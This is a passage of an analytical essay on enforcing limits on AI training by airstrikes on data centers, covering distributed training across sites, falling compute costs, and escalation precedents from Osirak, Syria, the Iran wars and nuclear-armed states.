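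Leading companies use far more computing than this. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. The computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips. A government could buy or requisition the chips, so the way large companies link their own data centers is a better guide to what a state could do.

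Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft is connecting its AI data centers to train one model across several regions. *Multicluster training*, a collection of technical notes, quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich calling this "inevitable" at the scale training runs are reaching.

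These companies can pay for very fast connections, but the four-region run that Google announced in April 2026 needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run trained a model with 12 billion weights more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional exchanges. In related tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training.

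Epoch AI has also described a hypothetical network for a very large training run. It would link 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber, and each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much as Colossus 2. They would exchange updates after every step, which would avoid the loss of quality seen with DiLoCo. Training would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single campus. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

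Companies still prefer one campus if they can get enough power there. A network of sites has more links that can fail and needs permits in more places, and a future training method might require faster connections than the network has. But utilities are reluctant to promise several gigawatts to a single customer. Iranian drones led the UAE to consider splitting up its AI campus, and a shortage of power could lead American companies to do the same. Countries with smaller campuses have another reason to use several, which is to match the capacity of a larger one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in northern China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 such data centers.

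Changes in how developers train models also favor using many sites. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt thousands of problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and copies in different places can do this with little contact, even if their weights are a few updates out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a training run with more than 800 participating machines or clusters, producing attempts took about four times as much computing as adjusting the weights.

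### Destroying nine sites out of ten

Suppose a developer divides its chips equally among ten sites, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. On average, though, only one site survives, with a tenth of the computing power. With 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's network, the chance of destroying them all would fall to 9 percent, but on average a tenth of the computing power would still survive. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten sites, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance at each.

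The outcomes at different sites would probably not be independent. One good source might reveal the whole network, or one false assumption might cause analysts to miss several sites at once. If the attacker always destroyed either everything or nothing, the chance of total success would be 90 percent, and the average surviving share would again be a tenth. The true chance of total success is probably between 35 and 90 percent, assuming a 90 percent chance of destroying each site. That assumption is generous, because an attacker can't bomb a site it has never heard of and can't know how many such sites there are. The IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, even though Iran declared it to the agency.

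Whether one surviving site matters depends on the attacker's goal. If the ten sites together had as many chips as Colossus 2, the survivor would have the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s. A training run that would have taken 90 days on all ten sites would take 900 days, or about two and a half years, on the survivor. A government trying to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead could consider that a success, because its own companies would keep working at full speed. MAIM requires the threat of this kind of damage, but it doesn't require destroying every site.

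The same result could be a failure for a coalition enforcing MIRI's agreement. The surviving site, running at half its maximum speed, would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four hours. The delay would still be valuable if superintelligence took far more computing than that.

The strikes on Iran similarly delayed a large arsenal but perhaps not a first bomb. An attacker can leave some machines running if the concern is a hundred bombs, but has to destroy nearly everything to prevent even one.

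Destroying every site matters most if the attacker wants to erase the model. In a DiLoCo run, each site holds a complete copy. If the sites in the earlier example exchanged updates every 500 steps, one surviving site would lose at most about 86 minutes of the other sites' work. Dividing the run among ten sites therefore creates nine backups, even if the developer only wanted more electricity. Other methods, such as the one Pluralis Research uses, split the model's weights among the participants so that none needs to hold the whole model.

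The surviving sites might not have to stop training. In the original DiLoCo, all the sites waited for one another at each exchange, so the loss of one could halt the rest. Google's newer version has a coordinating program that combines only the updates that arrive in time. A group of chips that comes back online copies the current model and rejoins. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. The system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work when divided into eight groups, compared with 58 percent for a single cluster that could shrink when chips failed and grow again when they recovered.

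Google designed this for broken chips, which return to service after a while. A bombed site stays out of service for months, and the run is slower that whole time. But a run that once would have ended with the loss of one building could now continue at seven eighths of its speed.

### How falling costs shrink the site that matters

These calculations treat the amount of computing that a dangerous model needs as fixed, but it is probably falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

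This estimate measures the cost of using a finished model, not of training one. It reflects cheaper chips and changes in companies' profit margins as well as better models. It also averages rates that vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another estimate in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about 3-fold on another. Training costs could be falling much more slowly than the cost of use.

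If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a job that needs N chips today will need N / gᵗ chips after t years. The table starts with a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 and gives the number of H100s that could produce an equally capable model in 90 days. The 3-fold rate is an illustrative assumption. The 13-fold rate would apply only if training costs fell as fast as the cost of using models, which is unlikely.

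| Years from now | H100s needed at 3-fold a year | H100s needed at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 500,000 | 115,000 |
| 2 | 167,000 | 8,900 |
| 3 | 56,000 | 680 |
| 5 | 6,200 | 4 |

Even at the slower rate, in just under four years the job would need only 24,000 H100s. These would fit in a 20-megawatt hall, which a government could probably bury.

A fixed limit on the size of training runs therefore becomes more permissive every year. At the 3-fold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Yudkowsky anticipated this when he proposed lowering the limit as training methods improved. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under the ban and give inspectors more places to check. If the limit on unmonitored chips stayed at 16, a job that now takes all of Colossus 2 would fit within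 that limit after a little more than ten years at the 3-fold rate, or about four and a half at the 13-fold rate. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, and no air force could find and destroy every pair of servers in the world.

Running a trained model already takes very little hardware. The best open models that can run on a single consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

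Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and about 3-fold at OpenAI. The most capable model each year will therefore probably still come from a huge campus or a network of large ones, so falling costs do little to weaken the third premise for MAIM. They weaken it much more for a ban on models above a certain level of ability, since airstrikes could enforce such a ban for only a limited number of years.

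An effective ban would slow the shrinking, since far fewer people would have enough chips to test new training methods. Methods already published, including DiLoCo, would remain available.

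## When a limited strike has grown into a wider war

The fourth premise is that a strike will not start a war that does more harm than the target would have done. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 support this premise, since neither country fired back. Iran fired back when it was struck in June 2025, but the fighting ended after twelve days. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 has entered its tenth month and spread across the Middle East.

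Retaliation is an attack the victim makes in return. It is not always escalation, because the victim can respond with a smaller attack, after which both sides stop. The attacker can escalate even if the victim does not retaliate, by bombing more kinds of targets or adopting a larger aim. A war can also spread to new countries without becoming more intense in the country where it began.

### Why Iraq and Syria did not hit back

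Saddam Hussein had few ways to retaliate when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Most of his army was at the front with Iran, nine months into that war. His best missile, the Soviet Scud-B, had a range of about 300 kilometers, too short to reach Israel from Iraqi territory. Iraqi bombers had the range but would have had to get past the Israeli air force. Israel announced the raid the next day, so he could not deny that it had happened. He complained to the United Nations and began a secret weapons program.

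Iraq did eventually attack Israel, firing about 40 longer-range missiles in January and February 1991, mostly at cities. But Saddam was trying to draw Israel into the Gulf War and split the coalition against him, so the attacks were hardly retaliation for a raid almost ten years earlier.

Syria was better able to respond in 2007. It had chemical weapons and Scuds that could reach Israel's cities. Bashar al-Assad knew exactly what Israel had destroyed, but hardly anyone else did. Syria announced only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. A few weeks later, Assad told the BBC that the target was an unused military building and Syria might respond politically instead of with missiles.

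Israel made it easier for Assad not to retaliate by staying silent about the strike. Ehud Olmert, the prime minister, reportedly asked Turkey to tell Assad that Israel planned no further attack and would keep quiet if Syria did. American officials did not publish their evidence until seven months later, when a Syrian missile attack would have looked like the start of a new war. Assad's restraint is therefore some evidence that secrecy helps, although he also had good reason to hold back because Syria would probably have lost a war.

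### How Iran answered in June 2025

In 2025 Israel attacked Iran openly, bombed Tehran and killed senior commanders, so Iran could not ignore the attack. Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, killing 28 people there, nearly all civilians. Human Rights Activists in Iran, an American group, counted 1,190 dead in Iran, at least 436 of them civilians.

The conflict escalated during those twelve days. Israel first struck Iranian nuclear sites, air defenses and commanders, and within two days it had also bombed fuel depots and a gas plant. American bombers joined the war on June 22.

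Iran's reply to the United States was much more restrained than its reply to Israel. On June 23 it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice through the Qatari government. Iranian officials pointed out that this matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped. Nobody died. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours. The next day, when Israeli aircraft were on their way to retaliate for an Iranian missile fired after the ceasefire began, he told Israel to bring its pilots home.

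Retaliation seems to have helped end this war. Iran's leaders could tell their public that they had hit an American base, and Trump could treat the matter as closed because no Americans had died. Iran also did not use its strongest economic weapon. Its parliament voted in favor of closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, but the government kept it open. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms, did not join the war.

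### The war that began in February 2026

The 2026 war was larger from the first day. American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), and Israeli aircraft dropped more than 1,200 bombs in a day. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. An American missile also hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, where 156 people died, 120 of them pupils.

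By March 1 Iran had fired at Israel and six Arab states that hosted American forces: Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran's targets soon included Qatar's main gas complex, a Saudi refinery and Amazon's data centers. Dawn reports that Iran also published a list of "tech targets" belonging to Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, arguing that such companies served its enemies' armed forces.

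Iran's attacks brought new states into the war, as Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back. Hezbollah began firing on Israel on March 2, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon the next day. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched an offensive in September and attacked Saudi airports in October.

The fighting has stopped several times. A two-week ceasefire began on April 8, but talks in Islamabad failed and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. On June 17 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. By Iran's account, the draft committed Iran not to acquire nuclear weapons and let it dilute its highly enriched uranium at home, which would have dealt with the material that two bombing campaigns had left behind. The arrangement lasted three weeks. *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (Elimam, Abouhassira and Mills, 2026) reports that Iran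 attacked three merchant ships in the strait, American aircraft bombed about 80 targets, and Trump said on July 10 that the ceasefire was no longer in effect, though the two sides would keep talking. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts by August, both of which had led only to pauses.

Between about 9,000 and 15,000 people have died. Estimates for Iran alone range from about 3,400, by a United Nations count, to 7,650, by the Norwegian-based group Hengaw. Lebanon's health ministry has counted 4,386 deaths there, and the World Health Organization has counted 2,361 in Yemen. About as many people may have died in those two countries as in Iran, although both had their own conflicts, which could have escalated anyway. Israel has lost 73 people, and the official American death toll is 23. *Another U.S. Soldier Is Dead as Iran War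 Casualties Rise* (Turse, 2026) put the official count of American casualties, most of them wounded, above 850 in September.

HRANA counted 3,636 dead in Iran in the first 39 days of the 2026 war, or about 93 a day, compared with about 99 a day in the June 2025 war. The group thinks it missed many military deaths in 2026, so the true rate was probably higher than in 2025. But most of the difference between the two wars comes from how long the second has lasted and how far it has spread.

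The economic damage has spread further than the fighting. Before the war, a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) describes Iranian attacks on shipping that nearly halted traffic and drove up the price of fuel and basic goods. In mid-November traffic was still about 65 percent below its prewar level. The Pentagon has estimated its spending on the war at $48.3 billion. Voters' anger about prices contributed to the Republicans' loss of Congress in November.

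The war also gave Iran something to trade that it had not used in 2025, the reopening of the strait. Becatoros and colleagues wrote in August that the United States and Israel had neither toppled Iran's government nor ended its nuclear program, and that the conflict had become a fight over the strait. In September Iran offered to reopen it within a week if the United States lifted the blockade, released frozen Iranian money and allowed oil sales, among other conditions. Trump publicly rejected the offer, but mediators kept working on a similar plan, according to Magdy and Lee (2026), in *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal*.

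By early December 2026 there was still no settlement. Days of talks with Qatari mediators had ended without a breakthrough at the start of November (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish*, 2026). Trump then suggested that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). But small American strikes and Iranian drone attacks continued through much of November, and on November 24 Iran ordered the Strait of Hormuz closed further while Qatar tried to revive the talks (Euronews, *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks*, 2026).

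### Did the 2025 strikes lead to the 2026 war?

The 2025 strikes are a case of delayed escalation if the 2026 war grew out of them, but they remain a fairly encouraging precedent for limited force if the war had separate causes.

There is good evidence that the first campaign and the second war were connected. Both governments again cited Iran's nuclear program, and because the first campaign had left the enriched uranium unaccounted for, they could use the same danger to justify bombing again. In February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the program he had described as obliterated. During the first campaign, Iran's missiles had also done bearable damage and Iran had not closed the Strait of Hormuz, which made a second war look less dangerous than it turned out to be.

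The June 2025 strikes may also have contributed to the war less directly, through sanctions. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the return of UN sanctions if Iran restored the access for inspectors that it had cut off after the strikes, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran's currency collapsed in December, protests followed, and in January 2026 security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump later cited those killings as a reason for war. But Iran's economy was weak long before the strikes, and the Europeans might have restored the sanctions anyway, because their right to do so was about to expire.

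The evidence for other aims is also strong. In his February 28 statement, Trump called for a change of government and listed grievances going back to the 1979 hostage crisis. The opening strikes killed political leaders, and the nuclear sites received much less attention than in 2025. Trump also warned of Iranian missiles that could reach the United States, which American intelligence did not expect before 2035. Negotiators were still discussing the nuclear program in February, and a government concerned only with uranium would have had reason to let them continue or to choose a much narrower attack.

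The 2025 strikes probably made another attack more likely, but they do not explain why the next one was so large. Without the killings in January and the hope that the Iranian government would fall, the United States and Israel might have bombed a few tunnel entrances and stopped. This is only moderately reassuring to advocates of limited strikes, because a government that bombs a facility without destroying it may come back later with a different aim, possibly with different officials in charge.

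### What went with restraint and what went with escalation

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could the victim do? | Very little while fighting Iran | Fire missiles at Israeli cities | Fire missiles and drones, threaten shipping | Much the same, with more help from allied militias |
| What did it know? | Who had attacked, and that the raid was over | The same, and that few others knew | Who had attacked, but not when they would stop | That the attackers wanted its government to fall |
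| Could it stay silent? | No | Yes | No, but it could make a token reply to the United States | No |
| What did the attacker want? | To destroy one reactor | To destroy one reactor | To cripple the nuclear program and, for Israel, the missile force | To topple the government, among other aims |
| What followed? | No military reply | No military reply | Ceasefire after 12 days | A regional war, still unsettled |

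The two attacks on Iran are the most useful pair to compare, because the country and its attackers were the same. Iran had missiles, drones and a long coast on the strait in both years, so its means of retaliation cannot explain the difference. The attackers' aim changed much more. In June 2025 Iran's leaders could expect to stay in power if they stopped fighting. In 2026 they had much less reason to hold back, since their enemies had killed the supreme leader and invited the public to overthrow the rest.

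Other things had also changed by 2026. Iran had shown restraint toward the United States in 2025 and suffered a bigger attack eight months later, which may have persuaded its commanders that restraint was a mistake. They had also prepared to fight in small units without central orders, which makes a measured reply harder to coordinate. In 2025 Trump could stop the war by restraining Israel, but in 2026 the United States was one of the two main attackers from the start, and no mediator had as much influence over it as Trump had over Israel.

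The ability to retaliate also mattered less than one might expect in the other cases. Syria could have hurt Israel badly but did nothing. Iraq may have held back only because it was weak, in which case Osirak is a poor guide to what a stronger country would do. All four cases fit the same pattern, in which the attacked country held back when the attack was clearly over and its leaders could survive without a large reply. Syria could save face by staying silent, and Iran by announcing its attack in advance, which made restraint easier.

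Four cases can support this only as a reasonable hypothesis. There are more possible explanations than cases, and the last two cases are not independent if one helped cause the other. Israel took part in every attack, and it presumably tends to strike when it expects to avoid serious consequences. Even if the four were a random sample, one regional war in four cases would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true risk of under 1 percent to about 81 percent.

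A policy that needs repeated strikes adds up these risks. If each strike has a chance q of starting a wide war, the chance of at least one such war after n strikes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each strike set a developer back by eight months, a coalition that wanted to hold it back for ten years would need 15 strikes. If each strike carried a 10 percent risk of a wide war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 79 percent. The risk might fall if the developer gave up after the second strike, or rise if its government drew the lesson that Iran may have drawn in 2025. A premise that looks safe for one strike is therefore much less safe for a campaign, and whether an attacker needs a campaign depends on how long each strike delays the developer.

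Yudkowsky would accept much greater risks than these, because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. A strike that led to a war killing 15,000 people would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about one in 500,000. But nobody can estimate the effect of an airstrike that precisely, and a strike could also increase the risk, for instance by driving the work into hidden sites or ending cooperation between the United States and China.

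### A data center with a powerful friend

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons hosts a 500-megawatt data center that breaks MIRI's agreement. Its government has refused inspections, and sanctions have failed. The country has a few hundred missiles that can reach its neighbors. A nuclear-armed ally supplied the chips, employs 50 engineers at the site and has promised in a treaty to defend it. A coalition is considering an airstrike.

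The government could retaliate without reaching the coalition's own territory. It could fire at the air bases the coalition used, or at commercial data centers in nearby countries, as Iran did. Neighbors would have to expect this if they let coalition aircraft take off from their territory, and some might refuse to. The damage would be much greater if the country also controlled a shipping route like the Strait of Hormuz.

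A strike on a data center would be hard to keep secret, because customers would notice the loss and satellites would photograph the damage. Article XII of MIRI's draft also rules out a secret attack. This makes it harder to disguise a war of conquest as enforcement, but it denies the target's government the excuse not to retaliate that Israel's silence gave Assad in 2007. That government could still choose a limited reply, like Iran's attack on Al Udeid. The coalition would then have to accept a few missile strikes without retaliating, which its own voters might not tolerate if anyone died.

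Article XII's ban on conquest and regime change would help more. The coalition could strengthen that promise by not attacking leaders, army bases or civilian power stations. But the host government might not believe it. Within a year, American strikes on Iran grew from attacks on three nuclear sites into a wider campaign in which the supreme leader was killed.

The ally's response is the hardest part to judge. Countries that backed bombed programs in the past have not fought to defend them. France, a nuclear power, only protested the strike on Osirak, even though it killed a French technician. North Korea only condemned Israel's raid on the reactor it had helped Syria build, though it had tested a nuclear bomb the year before. When bombs fell near the Bushehr power station in March 2026, Russia's nuclear company evacuated some of its staff. China and Russia were still warning against renewed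 military action in November, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026), but neither has joined the war.

None of those governments had promised to defend the country under attack. Even Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contains no such promise. An ally that had made one would risk losing its other allies' trust if it stood aside, and the deaths of 50 engineers would make it harder to do nothing. The coalition could warn the engineers to leave, but that would give the developer time to copy the model's weights to another country.

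If the ally had joined the agreement, it would have promised not to retaliate against a lawful Protective Action, and it could probably close the site by withdrawing its engineers and refusing to supply more chips. Otherwise, the coalition would have to plan for a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, and the raids on Iraq and Syria would provide very little evidence of how that would end.

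## Striking the facilities of a nuclear-armed state

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. The two countries with the largest AI projects are the United States, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, and China, which has hundreds. A strike on either is therefore the hardest test of the fourth premise, about escalation.

There is very little direct evidence. Fuhrmann's list of attacks on nuclear facilities includes none against a state that had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona in February 1991, but the missiles missed, and the two countries were already exchanging threats during the Gulf War. Three strikes that a much stronger government considered but did not carry out are more useful cases.

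### China before its first bomb

President Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already listed possible measures, including diplomatic pressure, sabotage, blockade, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In September, Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed parachuting commandos onto the Chinese nuclear sites.

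Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case against an attack in April 1964. He thought a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power too little to justify the political damage and military risk of attacking. The United States would still be vastly stronger, and China would have strong reasons not to use its bombs first. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites, and expected even a successful attack only to delay China's program.

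On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites, and the president accepted this. They left open the possibility of bombing the sites if the United States and China went to war for another reason, or of acting with the Soviet Union. When the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16.

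Robert Johnson's doubts about the intelligence were justified. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was making it. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, so an American strike that destroyed Baotou would not have delayed the test.

### Soviet threats in 1969

By 1969 China had a small arsenal and few ways to deliver it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March and clashed again in Xinjiang in August. On August 18 Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Soviet officials asked other governments similar questions. In September Victor Louis, a Moscow journalist with ties to the KGB, suggested in a London newspaper that an attack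 on the Chinese test site was possible.

The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea. A senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel turned into a major war. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and border talks began on October 20.

It is still unclear how close Soviet leaders came to attacking. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote that the defense minister had wanted a massive nuclear attack and that other officers had talked the leadership out of it, but Shevchenko was not present at those discussions. The threats may have been meant only to make China negotiate, in which case they worked. If Soviet leaders did seriously consider an attack, they had good reasons to decide against it. It could have led to a long war with a country of some 800 million people,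 and they could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb.

China was already building a plutonium plant inside a mountain at Fuling, and in the years after the crisis Mao had people in cities across the country dig shelters. Nobody carried out the threat, but it encouraged China to build underground, as sabotage later encouraged Iran to do.

### Yongbyon in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and the CIA thought that North Korea might already have one or two. William Perry, the US defense secretary, asked for a plan to destroy the site. He and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been confident they could destroy it without spreading radioactivity.

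They were much less confident about what would follow. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months, without counting civilians. Perry decided not to recommend the strike and proposed sanctions and more troops instead, even though North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On June 16 President Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its program. An agreement in October kept the reactor shut for about eight years, but North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

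Nuclear retaliation was not the main obstacle when the United States considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1964 and North Korea's in 1994. China did not yet have a bomb, and in the North Korean case Defense Secretary William Perry was worried about artillery. The United States and China can each do far more damage to the other today than any of these target countries could have done to its attacker.

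But the officials who dropped these plans also believed, correctly, that they could live with the other side's bomb. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no such reassurance. The three cases are therefore good evidence of how governments respond to an ordinary military danger, but much weaker evidence of what a government would do if it were convinced that a training run would end the human race.

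### When governments plan an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps studied strikes that governments carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. They compared pairs of countries statistically and found that a government was more likely to attack another state's nuclear facilities, or to consider it, when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, the target was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests were far apart.

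All three conditions held for the United States and China in 1963, ten years after they fought each other in Korea, but the United States did not attack. The conditions may better explain why a government starts planning a strike than whether it goes ahead. Today the two countries' interests are still far apart, but they have not fought a war for more than 70 years, and the target would be autocratic only if the United States attacked China.

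Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation did little to restrain threatened governments, but they studied the programs of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the finding should not be applied to the United States and China. The threat of a few hundred nuclear warheads may deter a government that would risk retaliation by as many conventional missiles.

### What nuclear doctrines cover

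No nuclear-armed state has publicly promised to answer an attack on a data center with nuclear weapons, but some nuclear-armed states have doctrines broad enough to allow it.

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack," such as an attack on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear forces and their command systems. The Biden administration's narrower 2022 review said that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but it did not rule out using them against a small range of other attacks with strategic effects. A few missiles aimed at a Texas data center would probably not meet either standard, but destroying half the country's computing power might.

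Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to conventional attacks that critically threaten the country's sovereignty or territory, and to attacks on state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Ukraine has since hit Russian long-range bombers in June 2025 and the Yandex and Sberbank data centers in October 2026, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. The October strikes are the only time anyone has bombed a nuclear power's data centers. The lack of a nuclear response is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the two countries had been at war for years, so Russia had plenty of other ways to hit back. An American strike on China would begin a war, and both sides would have to guess how far it would go.

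China has said since its first test that it will never use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack. Foreign analysts are not sure that China would keep this promise after every kind of attack. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear power stations, major dams or large cities. Specialists disagree about whether the passage concerned actual use or only signaling. In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a conventional attack endangered its nuclear forces or had comparable strategic effects.

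The risk that a strike is misunderstood may be greater than any risk arising from written doctrine. Inner Mongolia has both Huawei's large data center at Horinger and one of the three missile silo fields that American researchers found on satellite images in 2021. Chinese officers who saw American bombers heading for the region would have little time to decide which was the target. American officers would face the same problem if Chinese missiles were flying toward the United States, because radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries. Military and commercial computing also overlap, so an attack meant to stop a training run might disable something that a general considered part of the nuclear command system.

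### Doubts about sabotage between nuclear powers

MAIM depends on the United States and China finding each other's threats of sabotage believable. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, argues that these threats are not believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hundreds of targets is a plausible figure if the goal is to set back the whole country. Colossus 2 holds roughly 4 percent of American computing power, so destroying half would mean hitting more than 11 campuses of that size, and the actual number would be higher because most campuses are much smaller. Stopping a single company's project would take far fewer strikes, and the threat to do so is easier to believe.

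Mazarr's other objections apply even if the target list is short. They include the familiar problems of poor intelligence and unclear red lines. He also points out that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry. And if each side is ready to strike on ambiguous signs, each will be close to paranoid about the other.

He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Defenders can answer that sabotaging a data center is much less drastic than destroying a missile force, which is true of a cyberattack but less obvious if the sabotage is a bombing raid.

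Delaney is more sympathetic to MAIM and estimates probabilities for the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

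He doubts that China would act, mainly because it would fear escalation, especially if it struck American soil. Data centers are so important to economic and military power that the United States might see an attack as more hostile than China intended. An American government could also enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. But China could show where its limits were by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate before it escalated further.

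This last point supports MAIM much more than it supports bombing data centers. An airstrike would be needed only if the milder steps failed, and by then the attacker would be launching it in the middle of a crisis, against a government that had already refused several times to give way and had had months to move its weights and checkpoints.

Delaney's advice to policymakers depends on whether they prefer MAIM or an American race. Those who prefer MAIM should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They should also accept imperfect security, so that rivals can monitor the work and use hackers instead of missiles. Those who prefer the race should want hardened sites and a credible threat of severe retaliation. Such a threat makes a Chinese attack less likely, but makes war more likely if China attacks anyway.

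Another disagreement is over whether AGI will break the system of nuclear deterrence that has kept superpowers from fighting each other for 70 years, a question Goldstein and Salib (2025) raise in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable every warhead, because governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of missiles might survive. If so, a country that falls behind in AI can still rely on its arsenal and has less reason to bomb anybody. But if a superintelligence could disable the whole arsenal, that country has a strong reason to act early, while its warheads still deter retaliation.

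Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then protect themselves by gathering better intelligence, keeping up in AI and making their societies more resilient. India and Pakistan provide an encouraging precedent that he does not mention. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and in 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Neither is known to have broken the agreement, even in the fighting of May 2025.

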